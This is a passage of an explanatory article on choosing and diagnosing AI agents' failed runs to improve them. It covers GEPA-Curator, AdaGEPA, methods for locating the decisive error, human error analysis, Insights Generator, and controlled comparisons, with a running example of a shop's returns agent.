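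Curation costs money because the curator has to read long histories. The cheaper version cost about 31% more than GEPA overall. When Yu and colleagues stopped it after it had spent as much as GEPA, it still beat GEPA on seven of eight test sets and scored 10.1 points higher on average across all eight. The curator doesn't have to be stronger than the agent. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in every role, curation raised the AppWorld score from 57.3% to 65.0%, although the average gain on the four websites was only 1.7 points.

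### How much the choice of tasks contributes

GEPA-Curator changes both the tasks and the information that comes with them. Yu and colleagues tested the two changes separately, and also replaced the LLM with fixed rules. One rule skips a task for one pass after three successes in a row, and for three passes after three failures in a row. The other always provides the latest success. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the optimizer, and the first row is the simplified form of GEPA on which they built the curator:

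| Addition to GEPA | GitLab | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 37.4% | 23.9% |
| LLM chooses tasks | 84.2% | 46.9% | 27.7% |
| Fixed rule chooses tasks | 81.8% | 48.6% | 30.2% |
| LLM chooses past successes | 84.7% | 46.8% | 35.9% |
| Fixed rule provides latest success | 84.1% | 42.4% | 27.2% |
| LLM chooses both | 88.6% | 58.7% | 46.2% |
| Fixed rules choose both | 85.1% | 52.0% | 36.4% |

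On AppWorld, choosing tasks helped, but the fixed rule chose slightly better tasks than the LLM did. The LLM did better on GitLab, where another LLM grades the runs and sometimes gives inconsistent verdicts. A model that reads the runs can spot inconsistencies that a rule counting only passes and failures would miss. If the shop has a reliable checker for its practice tasks, it may not need an LLM to choose among them.

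On AppWorld, the LLM's advantage was clearer in choosing which past success to show. The two parts also worked better together than their separate gains would suggest. The GitLab scores should be read with some caution because Yu and colleagues measured them on the same tasks they had used to pick the best prompt.

Filtering failures after the agent had run did much worse. The agent attempted every task in a random batch, and a model then discarded the failures that seemed to hold no lesson for the prompt. This version scored 31.4% on the normal AppWorld test and 16.4% on the harder one. Yu and colleagues suggest that it wasted runs on tasks it then discarded. The filter probably discarded some useful failures too, since ordinary GEPA runs the same kinds of tasks and scored higher. This matters for the shop because its discriminator also has to choose among runs that have already happened.

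Curation also helped less on question-answering tasks with simple reference answers. The average score over four such benchmarks rose from 56.8% to 57.9%, and the score on one of them fell.

### Checking the curator's decisions

In the GoBrowse runs with Gemini, the curator judged 75 of 1,581 training tasks (4.7%) impossible or erratically graded at some point. Even at that rate, a random batch of 16 tasks has a 1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁶ ≈ 54% chance of containing at least one. The agent also fails these tasks more often than others, which matters because GEPA learns from failures.

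Yu and colleagues reviewed these diagnoses by hand. Most had an identifiable cause, such as a missing website feature or a task that left out necessary information. Of the 83 diagnoses (some tasks received two), 8 were speculative and the curator later reversed another 6.

A second audit tested whether the curator responded correctly to evidence in a task's history. For example, it should run a task again if an accepted revision turned a success into a failure, and skip it if similar runs had received inconsistent verdicts. Claude Opus 5 ran 92.6% of the tasks it should have run and skipped 95.3% of those it should have skipped. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 86.1% and 83.8%. The reference answers came from these rules and from another model, GPT-6 Astra, not from people. The audit also can't show that each decision improved the agent, since a curator could follow the rules perfectly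 and still pick tasks from which the agent learns little.

The curator at least has a fairly well-defined question to answer. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, people sorted failures on a software benchmark into agent errors and defective tasks, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.929. On a similar measure, the annotators who judged whether customer-service runs were informative reached only 0.48.

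To use such a curator, the shop's staff would first need a copy of the shop in which the agent can attempt the same requests repeatedly. The curator would probably keep running the wrong-item requests, which succeed half the time. It should soon skip the requests that fail because of the date format, since no prompt can repair the refund tool. Skipping them avoids needless changes to the prompt but leaves 80 failures a week, so someone has to read the curator's reasons for skipping requests and report the date-format fault to a developer.

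The double refund is the most worrying. The agent handles these requests correctly 95% of the time, so it has an 86% chance of succeeding three times in a row, and the curator could easily conclude that the agent has mastered them. The curator's instructions don't take into account that each failure costs £60.

### AdaGEPA and the current prompt's weaknesses

Removing unhelpful tasks still leaves the question of which of the others to use next. Chen, Wang and Chen (2026), in *AdaGEPA*, try to match the examples to the current prompt's weaknesses, using fixed rules and no extra model calls. They define the value of a batch a by how much it should raise the best validation score found so far, compared with the batch GEPA would have used:

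advantage(a) = E[best score after using a] − E[best score after using the default batch]

E stands for the average over the different revisions that chance could produce from the same batch. This quantity is close to the definition of an informative case, but it covers only the next revision. Nobody can calculate it beforehand, so AdaGEPA relies on records of where the current prompt does badly.

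GEPA reads three examples per revision in these experiments. AdaGEPA keeps two of them and may replace the third with one that targets a weakness. If the returns agent's current prompt handled refunds well but often failed on exchanges, AdaGEPA could swap in an exchange. Chen, Wang and Chen had first tried replacing all three examples with ones the prompt found hard or had rarely seen. On a dialogue benchmark, this gave better prompts early on but stalled while ordinary GEPA kept improving. Replacing one example at random didn't help either, so AdaGEPA's gain seems to come from targeting a weakness.

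With equal numbers of runs, AdaGEPA finished 0.7 to 3.0 points ahead of GEPA on all six benchmarks in the main experiments. Its lead was 2.5 points on the Schema-Guided Dialogue benchmark, where a model tracks what a customer wants during a conversation. In two repeat studies on that benchmark, AdaGEPA led by 1.8 and 1.6 points halfway through, but GEPA had caught up by the end. Choosing examples this way may therefore find good prompts sooner without finding better ones in the end, which is still useful if runs are expensive.

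Chen, Wang and Chen also found that success on a small batch is a poor predictor of success elsewhere. Of 458 revisions that had improved the score on their own three examples, only 233 (51%) also improved it on the full validation set, while 171 lowered it. The revisions came from runs of GEPA and several experimental selection methods.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

After a failure is chosen, someone has to work out where in the run it began. Researchers usually look for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. If the returns agent picks the wrong blue jumper at step 4, issues the refund at step 9 and gets a complaint at step 12, the decisive error is at step 4, even though the problem only becomes visible later.

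Finding some error is much easier than finding the decisive one, because a run can contain several. TRAIL, a benchmark where models must find and classify every error, has 841 labelled errors in 148 runs, an average of nearly six per run, according to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026).

The most common benchmark for finding the decisive error is Who&When, a collection of failed runs by teams of agents in which people have marked the step at fault. Early results were poor. *Scope Delineation Before Localization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, reading each run in one go, found the exact step in 13.5% of short runs (about 9 steps on average) and 3.5% of long ones (about 50 steps). The paper's method, which first shortlists suspicious steps, raised these figures to 33.3% and 27.8%. A random shortlist did almost as well on the short runs (31.8%)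 but reached only 14.8% on the long ones, so a good shortlist seems to matter mainly on long runs.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent scores. In its method, a model first maps which steps use information from which earlier steps. The model then lists possible errors, traces each one's source and effects, and picks the one whose correction would most plausibly have saved the run. In one run, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a ranking at step 12, another overlooked *Demon Slayer* in it at step 16, and the team answered five instead of six at step 19. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the one to correct.

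Deng and colleagues also tested the method on *Who&When Pro* (2026), a newer benchmark with 12,326 failed runs. Its creators replayed the start of a successful run, inserted an error and let the run continue. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, they kept a run only if the error turned success into failure, so they know which step was responsible and don't depend on anyone's reading of the run. The ranges below cover three models, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max:

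| Method | Who&When, exact step | Who&When, within three steps | Who&When Pro, exact step | Who&When Pro, type of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the whole run once | 15–18% | 61–73% | 68–72% | 26–28% |
| Model repeatedly halves the run | 32–38% | 61–65% | 64–70% | 25–26% |
| DeFA | 49–53% | 69–72% | 76–80% | 34–41% |

The choice of method matters if we need the exact step, but much less if a person will read the surrounding steps anyway, because a single reading lands within three steps of the error about as often as DeFA does. DeFA needs almost nine model calls per run, so the shop could reasonably start with a single reading and have its staff check a few steps either side.

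LLMs still do much worse on long runs. With GLM-5.2, DeFA found the exact step in 45.8% of Who&When runs with 11 to 32 steps, but only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130. Length probably explains part of the gap between Who&When and Who&When Pro, since many runs in Who&When Pro are short. Inserted errors may also stand out more than natural ones, and people can reasonably disagree about which step of a natural failure was decisive. The best current models may score higher, because Deng and colleagues tested none from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Special training can also improve scores. *AgenTracer* trained a small model on runs with known errors, and that model outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When.

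### Finding the place and explaining the cause

Models are much better at finding an error than at explaining it. On Who&When Pro, DeFA's best score was 80.3% for finding the step where the error occurred but 41.0% for identifying the type of error.

*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in written explanations. LLM graders checked each step of runs from two benchmarks, τ-bench's retail tasks and a set of data-science tasks. Three experienced data scientists then reviewed the steps flagged as errors. The reviewers agreed with about 88% of the strongest grader's error locations but only about 65% of its explanations. Across all 1,131 flags, they accepted the location for 75% and both the location and the explanation for 49%.

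The 88% is compatible with the much lower scores on Who&When because Pisupati and colleagues' graders could flag any error, including an unnecessary tool call, and didn't have to say which one caused the run to fail. The reviewers also looked only at flagged steps, so missing an error didn't lower a grader's score. The grader based on Qwen3 put 87% of its flags in the right place, but it found 216 genuine errors while one based on GPT-OSS-120B found 362 in the same runs, so it must have missed at least 146. More reasoning reduced the share of false alarms. The reviewers rejected 41% of GPT-OSS-120B's flags when it reasoned briefly and 16% when it reasoned at length.

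For the returns agent, a wrong explanation could easily do more harm than a missing one. If a model correctly flags the step where the agent refunded the wrong jumper, but attributes the error to a misunderstanding of the returns policy, an optimizer may rewrite the policy instructions without fixing the real fault. Staff can use the flagged step to decide where to start reading, but they should check the explanation before anyone acts on it.

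Even imperfect diagnoses can improve an agent. Deng and colleagues put DeFA into Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from past runs into written instructions, in place of its usual analysis of failed runs. They used 100 spreadsheet tasks to write the instructions and another 100 to test them. Accuracy rose by 6 to 15 points in all four combinations of model and starting instructions, and by 9 on average. Because DeFA replaced the whole analysis, we can't tell how much of the gain came from finding the right step and how much from explaining it better. *AgentDebug* reports a 26% relative increase in task success when agents received corrections based on the step where the failure began.

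## Having people choose and read the cases

Models often explain failures wrongly, so people have to read at least some of the runs. These readers can also find faults that nobody thought to write a rule or prompt for. The usual method is error analysis, in which a person notes what went wrong in each run they read and builds a list of failure types from the notes.

### Error analysis

In *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, Husain and Shankar (2025) describe the procedure they teach engineers and product managers. First, someone who knows the business reads a representative set of runs and writes a free-form note on each problem, a step known as open coding.

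At first, the reader notes only the first thing that went wrong in each run, because early mistakes often cause later ones. If the returns agent looks up the wrong order, it may then apply the wrong deadline and refuse the refund, and noting all three mistakes would count one fault three times. But an agent can also recover from its first mistake and then fail for another reason, so readers who have time can note every independent failure.

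The next step, axial coding, is to group similar notes into failure types. An LLM can suggest the groups, but it may leave some out. *Standout Ideas from Lesson 3 and Chapter 4 of the Course Reader* (Bakshi, 2025) describes a lesson in which ChatGPT grouped a set of notes and missed the type "did not invoke tool". Husain and Shankar's course therefore has people assign the notes to groups by hand, which reveals any that don't fit.

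The reader then counts the failures of each type and keeps reading until new runs no longer reveal new types or change existing ones. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, recommend reading at least 100 varied runs, and more if the reader is still learning from them.

Husain and Shankar prefer to have one expert make these decisions. This avoids disputes like those among the annotators of the customer-service runs, who agreed only moderately on which runs were informative. But the list of types then reflects one person's blind spots.

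### A tally for the returns agent

The shop's staff read their 200 random runs and 100 chosen runs in this way. They take the counts from the random runs alone. Each failure in the random 200 stands for about ten in the week's 2,000 runs:

| Failure type | Random 200 | Estimate for the week | Cost of each | Cost a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't explain how to send the item back | 11 | 110 | £1 | £110 |
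| The refund tool rejects the date format | 8 | 80 | £3 | £240 |
| The agent refunds the wrong one of two similar items | 5 | 50 | £8 | £400 |
| The agent rejects a return that the policy allows | 4 | 40 | £9 | £360 |
| The agent refunds the same purchase twice | 0 | 4 | £60 | £240 |
| Other failures | 12 | 120 | varies | not estimated |

The most frequent type costs the least in total. The random sample contains no double refunds. The staff found one among the chosen runs, wrote a rule that compares total refunds with the price paid, and applied it to all 2,000 runs to get the figure of four.

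The ranking of faults by cost is uncertain because the counts are small. Five wrong-item refunds in 200 runs are consistent with about 16 to 115 a week, so the staff can't be sure that this fault costs more than wrongly rejected returns. They can be fairly confident that missing return instructions are common and cheap. The runs don't record what the shop pays for a lost parcel or an angry customer, so those costs come from people who know them.

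### Why reading comes before the rubric

People often don't know what their criteria are until they have seen some outputs, so it can be hard to write a rubric before reading any runs. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use a tool called EvalGen to evaluate a prompt for extracting names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. In EvalGen, GPT-4 suggests criteria and writes automatic checks for them. The user marks outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those marks.

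Five of the nine participants changed their standards as they went, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. They wanted new criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two of them began by failing any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they decided it was enough for most entities to be proper nouns. Another participant couldn't decide how to treat names taken from hashtags, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

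Drift also affects earlier marks. One participant twice failed an output that seemed acceptable, just to be consistent with marks they had already given. Several others went back and changed their earlier marks.

Eight of the nine participants were still pleasantly surprised by how well GPT-4's suggested criteria matched what they wanted. But one of the two who marked outputs before choosing criteria discovered rules that weren't in the prompt, and one who had chosen criteria first said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples beforehand. Marking first didn't prevent drift, since people kept refining their criteria afterwards. The study was small, with sessions of about an hour, but an agent run gives a reader more to judge than a list of names does, so drift is probably at least as common when people judge agent runs.

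Suppose the shop accepts returns for 30 days, and a reader at first passes every run in which the agent refuses a return on day 31. The reader then learns that several of these customers received their parcels a week late, and decides that the 30 days should start at delivery. The reader has to recheck the earlier refusals. If the staff had written the rubric before reading any runs, an LLM grader would have passed all of those refusals.

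### What limits human readers

Reading runs takes a lot of time. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, report spending 60–80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation. The work also has to be repeated, because products and customers change. hamel.dev's *How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?* (2025) suggests reading at least 100 new runs in each review, typically every two to four weeks, and 10 to 20 a week between reviews. At three minutes each, reading the shop's 300 runs takes 15 hours a week.

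People also get tired. EvalGen's marking screen had a button labelled "I'm Tired", and some participants stopped after ten outputs.

A reader can stop finding new types of failure long before they have found them all. With four double refunds among 2,000 runs, a random sample of 200 has about a 66% chance of containing none of them.

Some patterns only show up when a reader compares several runs. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Chatrath and Xue, 2026), a post for the data company Scale AI, describes an agent that edits spreadsheets. In 17 runs, the agent changed the same Excel setting to fix a problem, and all 17 failed. The change looks reasonable in any one run, so a reader would have to see several to suspect that it never works.

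### The Error Discovery tool

A model can reduce the work by sorting and searching the cases while a person makes the judgments. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes a tool for this called Error Discovery, a set of written instructions for a coding agent such as Claude Code. Shankar demonstrated it in June 2026.

In the published instructions, ai-evals-course's *Error Discovery Skill* (2026), the coding agent first studies the data, then builds a small web page for reading and annotating it. It also clusters the records by their features and picks varied ones to start with. According to Husain and Shankar's *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* (2025), whenever the person saves a note, the agent updates the list of failure types, then looks for similar cases or different failures to show next. It also checks earlier records for each new type, which is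 useful when criteria drift.

This is a form of active learning, in which a program chooses the most useful examples for a person to label. For the returns agent, a note such as "refunded the grey jumper instead of the blue one" would prompt a search for other orders with similar items. The person then accepts or rejects each suggested order.

Husain and Shankar advise people to annotate at least 30 runs before seeing any suggestions from a model, because early suggestions can bias their judgment and make them miss failures that depend on knowledge of the product. They also recommend including some random runs in every batch. A search based on existing notes will mostly find more of what the annotator has already noticed.

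Husain reports no test of whether the tool finds more failure types, or finds them faster, than reading at random. The tool's design is based on experience and on the work on criteria drift.

In September, Husain (2026) tried Anthropic's new evaluation tool on conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant. Before anyone had read the conversations, the tool suggested several possible failures and asked the user to choose one to build a grader for. Husain objected that there was no way to know whether the failure it recommended, about transferring calls, was real or important. Yet the tool found more problems unaided than any other automatic approach Husain had seen. A model's list of suspected failures can therefore be useful, even if a person should decide which ones matter.

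### Insights Generator

Error Discovery still depends on a person reading run after run. Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026), in *Insights Generator*, have models read all the runs and give people a report. An LLM called the orchestrator directs two kinds of helper:

- A scout reads a sample, typically 50 to 200 runs, and proposes patterns, including steps that the agent should have taken but didn't.
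- An investigator takes one proposed pattern and tests it on all the runs, or on a large subset. A cheaper model extracts the relevant facts from each run, and the investigator compares groups, such as successes and failures.

The investigator labels each pattern confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. The report is meant to contain only confirmed patterns, each with its frequency, example runs and usually a suggested fix. The runs stay in a database that the models query with code, because they are too long for a model to read all at once.

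An agent answering expert-level exam questions gave 112 wrong answers for which it had used Python, and 94 of them came from code that ran without errors but solved the wrong mathematical problem. The agent cross-checked its work in 19 runs but never caught the mistake, because it only checked whether the calculation was self-consistent.

For the returns agent, a scout might notice a few wrong refunds on orders with two similar items. An investigator could then record, for every run that week, whether the order had similar items and whether the agent asked which one the customer meant. If most of the wrong refunds came from runs where the agent didn't ask, the staff would know what to change.

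### Experts who used the reports

Manglik and colleagues tested whether the reports are useful by having twelve professional software engineers who build agents use them to improve a scaffold for SpreadsheetBench, a benchmark of spreadsheet tasks. Six engineers received a report from Insights Generator, and six received one from the strongest alternative, in which Claude Code splits the work between similar helpers but has no shared database. The researchers assigned the reports at random and didn't tell the engineers which system had written theirs.

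Each engineer had up to an hour and a half, a coding assistant and the 250 runs the report was based on. They could change the prompts and the agent's control loop, but not the model or the number of turns. The researchers then ran each edited scaffold three times on 100 held-out tasks. They later repeated the study with 16 other engineers on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of long tasks in law, banking and consulting, giving each engineer two hours and running each edited scaffold once on 144 held-out tasks.

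| Benchmark | Unmodified scaffold | Alternative's report | Insights Generator's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench (6 engineers per report) | 27.0% | 43.2% | 57.4% |
| APEX-Agents (8 engineers per report) | 19.4% | 18.4% | 20.5% |

On the spreadsheet tasks, engineers gained 30.4 points with Insights Generator's report and 16.2 with the alternative's report. The 14.2-point gap between the groups is statistically significant (p = 0.016), with a 95% confidence interval from 3.6 to 24.8 points. It stays significant if any one engineer is left out.

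The gain over the unmodified scaffold is harder to interpret, because part of the rise from 27.0% may come from a change of model. The training runs came from GPT-5.2, but the edited scaffolds ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The paper describes the study as using a GPT-5.2 scaffold and warns that the two models' baseline scores aren't comparable. This wouldn't affect the gap between the groups, since both used the same model.

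However, the six engineers in each group all read the same report. The result shows that one report was more useful than another, but a second pair of reports might have differed less. No group worked without a report, so we don't know how well the engineers would have done by reading the runs themselves.

On APEX-Agents, neither report helped much. The gap between the groups was about three tasks out of 144 (p = 0.053), and the scaffolds edited by engineers with Insights Generator's report solved only one or two more tasks on average than the unmodified scaffold. Agents may fail long professional tasks for reasons that nobody can fix in two hours of editing prompts and code.

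### Expert ratings and the LLM judge

Manglik and colleagues also had an LLM judge compare whole reports in pairs and choose the one more useful for fixing the agent. Across the spreadsheet and exam benchmarks, Insights Generator won 76.0% of its comparisons against a pool of systems, while the strongest alternative won 60.7% of its own. The judge was Claude Opus 4.6, which also powered all the systems. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the win rates were similar, at 79.9% and 64.3%.

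Human experts had no such preference. Twelve of them rated every finding in one spreadsheet report from each system, 23 findings in all, without knowing which system had produced it. On a scale from 1 to 5, Insights Generator's findings averaged 4.25 and the alternative's 4.22. The experts rated Insights Generator slightly higher on depth and slightly lower on correctness, but neither difference was significant.

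This doesn't prove the judge was wrong. The experts' chance-corrected agreement was only 0.10, so their ratings could easily have missed a real difference. They also rated findings one at a time, while the judge compared whole reports. When the same judge scored the spreadsheet reports against a rubric, the gap nearly disappeared there too, with scores of 1.20 and 1.12 out of 3.

The judges may favour reports with more findings, even unsupported ones. Manglik and colleagues had a model check each finding in the APEX-Agents reports against the runs it cited, then removed the findings the model classed as unsupported. The judges preferred the unfiltered report in 13 of 16 direct comparisons.

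Every run cited in the spreadsheet and exam reports existed, but only 62% of the quotations in the spreadsheet reports and 41% of those in the exam reports matched the runs word for word. Readers should therefore open the cited runs before acting on a finding.

### Leaving the repairs to a model

In another experiment, a coding agent took the engineers' place. It edited the scaffold, collected new runs, received a new report and tried again for several rounds. Some versions of the coding agent got no report, and some got neither a report nor the runs. The spreadsheet scores below come from the round that did best on separate validation tasks, averaged over two trials unless noted:

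| What the coding agent received | SpreadsheetBench | APEX-Agents, round chosen on validation tasks | APEX-Agents, best round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insights Generator's report | 84% | 28 of 144 | 42 of 144 |
| Alternative's report | 79% | 23 | 32 |
| Runs but no report | 83% (one trial) | 39 | 39 |
| Neither | 78% | 35 | 35 |
| Unmodified scaffold | 41–44% | 30.8 on average | 30.8 on average |

The 42 tasks are the highest score on APEX-Agents, but the researchers picked that round using the test results. A developer choosing by the validation tasks would have got 28, fewer than with no changes. The coding agent that read the runs without a report would have reached 39. Each APEX-Agents result comes from a single trial, so the differences may be partly luck, but they give little reason to think that a coding agent needs the report.

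Working without evidence caused one clear failure. In the first spreadsheet trial, the coding agent that saw neither runs nor reports raised the score to 80% in its first round. It then told the spreadsheet agent to write a best estimate when unsure of a value. The spreadsheet agent filled in some cells that should have been left blank, and the score fell to 58%. Someone who had read a few runs and knew how the tasks were graded would probably have caught this.

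A report on the spreadsheet or exam runs cost $44 on average and took 48 minutes. On the longer APEX-Agents runs, it cost about $174, or $19 with the open model GLM-5.3 Flash. With a spending limit of $10 or $25, the system ran out of money before sending out any investigators, so those reports contained only untested patterns.

The shop couldn't hand over the whole job, even at full price. Nobody has graded most of its runs, so investigators could separate successes from failures only by using the staff's verdicts on the runs the staff had read, or other signs such as complaints. A scout that samples 200 runs is as likely as a person to miss all four double refunds, and an investigator can't test a pattern that nobody has proposed. Once the staff have found a double refund and know that each one costs £60, they can ask for a search of every run.

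## Checking that the chosen cases improved the agent

To test whether a discriminator's picks help more than randomly chosen cases, developers can use each set to improve a separate copy of the agent, then compare the two copies on new tasks.

### A controlled test for the returns agent

The shop's staff have about 40 failures from their 200 random runs and 70 from their 100 chosen runs. To test the discriminator, they run a prompt optimizer on 20 of the chosen failures and, separately, on 20 of the random failures, with the same limit on runs and spending. They do this five times, drawing a new 20 from each group each time. The agent then uses each of the ten resulting prompts to handle the same 200 held-out requests in a test copy of the shop. The staff have worked out the correct outcome of each request beforehand.

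Both groups supply the same number of failures, so the test measures whether the agent learns more from failures the discriminator chose than from ordinary ones. If the staff compared 100 chosen runs with 100 random runs, the result would also reflect the discriminator finding 70 failures instead of 20. Finding more failures is useful too, but the staff might find as many by picking long conversations.

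The budget should include the resources used to choose the cases. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) cites studies in which elaborate selection methods often failed to beat random selection consistently, and were rarely the best option once the researchers accounted for computation.

Suppose the results look like this, averaged over the five prompts in each group:

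| | Starting prompt | Prompts from random failures | Prompts from chosen failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of 200 | 160 | 166 | 170 |
| Previously wrong, now correct | – | 10 | 22 |
| Previously correct, now wrong | – | 4 | 12 |

Prompts based on the chosen failures did two percentage points better, but they also broke three times as many requests that used to work. Whether the shop should accept that tradeoff depends on which requests broke, since a double refund costs far more than a reply that leaves out return instructions.

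Some results will change between correct and wrong by chance. About 100 requests a week involve two similar items, so the held-out set should contain about ten of them. The agent gets these right half the time, so even with an unchanged prompt, two or three of the ten would go from correct to wrong between one attempt and the next, and as many would go from wrong to correct. The staff should therefore run the starting prompt twice to see how many results change without a new prompt.

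The two-point lead could also be due to chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs on a software benchmark and found that an agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run of each task was counted. By the usual formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 5-point difference at success rates near 80%, you need about 1,000 independent runs per group. For a 2-point difference, you need about 6,300. Optimizers add more variation because they write a different prompt each time they run. *MAGE* (2026) recommends running the optimizer at least five times with different random seeds and reporting the spread as well as the mean.

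Even a large test can miss rare faults. Only about eight of the 200 requests would risk a double refund, and the agent handles each of those correctly 95% of the time. The staff therefore need a separate set of requests to test for this fault. With 100 at-risk requests, they could expect the agent to issue about five double refunds with the starting prompt.

### How much choosing has added in published tests

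*Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) compared random selection with five ways of choosing fine-tuning examples by difficulty, and found that random selection was consistently competitive and often best.

In *DataSense-Bench*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether recent AI agents could do better at choosing runs to train a small model, Qwen3-4B. Each agent had four hours to study a pool of recorded runs, pick equal-sized sets, and rank them by how much it expected each to improve the small model. The agent could run the small model but not train it. The researchers then trained a fresh copy on each set in the same way. Every agent made its selection three times.

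| Training data | Tool use, accuracy (50 runs per set) | Terminal tasks, score out of 100 (1,000 runs per set) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 4.1 |
| Random set | 34.8% | 11.6 |
| Agents' top-ranked sets | 35.1–36.5% | 11.0–12.5 |

Training on any set of runs produced most of the improvement. Choosing the runs added at most 1.8 points on tool use and 1.0 on terminal tasks, where two of the ten agents did worse than random selection. The same agent's score often varied by a point or more across its three selections. All six agents tested on tool use beat random selection, but the comparison used the same random score for all of them, so an unusually low random score could explain that result.

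The agents were also unreliable at ranking their own sets. GPT-6 Astra put its best set first in all three attempts on tool-use tasks but in only one of three on terminal tasks. The small model learned by imitating the selected runs, so these results don't measure how well the agents would choose failures for a person or an optimizer to diagnose.

A control can also show that an optimizer could have done as well without the failures. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) tested a method that improves prompts without analyzing failures. A model writes a new prompt from a few random training examples, and the program keeps it if it beats the previous best on validation tasks. With GPT-4.1-mini, this method matched GEPA's average score over six benchmarks with 55% fewer runs.

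GEPA was six points better on HotpotQA, so reading the agent's runs may help more on tasks that need several steps of reasoning. The tie is also approximate, because the budgets differed and the scores come from a single seed. But a developer who compares a new prompt only with the old one could easily think the chosen failures produced a gain that came from writing many prompts and keeping the best.

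### Showing the optimizer failures, successes or both

GEPA learns from all the cases in a random batch, including successes. In *What Should the Reflector See?*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) compared nine strategies for choosing what to show the reflector, the model that rewrites the prompt. They tested the strategies on five datasets, using Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, both to answer the questions and to rewrite the prompt.

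Each search lasted 20 rounds. In each round, the program tried an existing prompt on 20 random training questions. The strategy then picked five groups of three results, and the reflector wrote one revision of the prompt from each group. Under most strategies, a revision had to beat the existing prompt on the three questions it was based on, and the best one to pass went on to a validation set of about 100 to 150 questions. After the last round, the program returned the prompt with the highest validation score. Zhou and Cheng then scored that prompt three times on separate test questions.

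These are the changes in test score, in percentage points, for five of the strategies:

| What the reflector reads | LiveBench-Math | OlympiadBench (maths) | GPQA (science) | HotpotQA | IFBench (following instructions) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures only | +33.7 | +7.6 | −3.1 | −0.7 | +2.3 | +8.0 |
| Balanced mix of failures and successes | +28.2 | +6.2 | −2.7 | −0.7 | +6.2 | +7.5 |
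| Random mix | +13.3 | +0.2 | −0.4 | +2.7 | +2.5 | +3.6 |
| No examples, but revisions must pass the three-question check | +12.2 | +5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 | +6.5 | +4.5 |
| No examples and no check | +6.8 | +5.1 | −3.6 | −0.9 | −0.5 | +1.4 |

Using only failures gave the largest average gain, but most of it came from LiveBench-Math. Over the other four datasets, the average gain was about 1.5 points with only failures, 1.3 with a random mix and 2.3 with a balanced mix. When Zhou and Cheng ranked the nine strategies within each dataset and averaged the ranks, the balanced mix tied for first with the strategy that used no examples but kept the check.

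The small differences between strategies are weak evidence that one is better than another. On HotpotQA, the searches using failures alone and the balanced mix both ended with the original prompt, so their 0.7-point losses are measurement noise. Each strategy also had only one search per dataset, and the strategies used different numbers of model calls even though they had the same number of rounds.

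Counting repaired and broken answers separately helps explain the results. On LiveBench-Math, the failures-only prompt repaired 37 answers and broke 3 in its first test. The balanced prompt repaired 30 and broke 10, even though its reflector had seen successes as well as failures. On GPQA, the failures-only prompt repaired 14 answers and broke 19. The model had already answered most GPQA questions correctly, so there were more correct answers to break.

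### Why beating the parent prompt isn't enough

The strategy with no examples and no check ranked best at producing revised prompts that beat the prompts they were based on when tested on the validation set, but its final prompts had the worst average rank on the test questions.

A revision can beat its parent and still be worse than the best prompt found so far, because the parent, as in GEPA, doesn't need a high overall score. With failures alone, the search took about 3 rounds on average for each improvement on a parent and about 10 for each improvement on the best prompt. Improving on the best prompt also took more rounds under every other strategy.

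The best validation score can also be misleading. When a program compares many prompts on the same questions and keeps the highest scorer, it selects partly for luck and quirks of those questions. Across the nine strategies, the average gain on IFBench was 10.7 points in validation but 2.9 on the test. On GPQA, a 4.9-point gain in validation became a 1.7-point loss on the test. Every strategy that changed the GPQA prompt lowered the test score.

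Selection doesn't explain the whole difference, because test gains on the two maths datasets were larger than validation gains. The test questions in those datasets may have had more room for improvement.

### A repair that suits one agent may not suit another

Developers often use a stronger model to decide how to fix a failed run. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, tested whether its choices help the agent that will use the fix. They defined a repair r as replacing one action in a failed run, after which some agent e, the executor, carries on from that point. The repair's net gain is

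R_e(r) = p_e(h, a′) − p_e(h, a)

Here h is everything that happened before the chosen step, a is the original action and a′ is its replacement. The term p_e(h, a) is the probability that the run succeeds if the executor continues after action a. The original action sometimes succeeds on a second attempt, and subtracting this term avoids crediting the repair for that.

Suppose the returns agent refunded the wrong jumper and the staff are considering two repairs. They estimate the chance of success with and without each repair by letting the returns agent and a stronger model finish the run many times:

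| Executor | Ask which jumper the customer means (step 3) | Reread the order before refunding (step 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Returns agent | 50% → 90%, net gain 0.40 | 40% → 50%, net gain 0.10 |
| Stronger model | 95% → 95%, net gain 0 | 60% → 90%, net gain 0.30 |

The stronger model doesn't need help at step 3 because it will ask the customer later anyway. Its trial runs therefore make the repair at step 8 look better, though that repair barely helps the returns agent.

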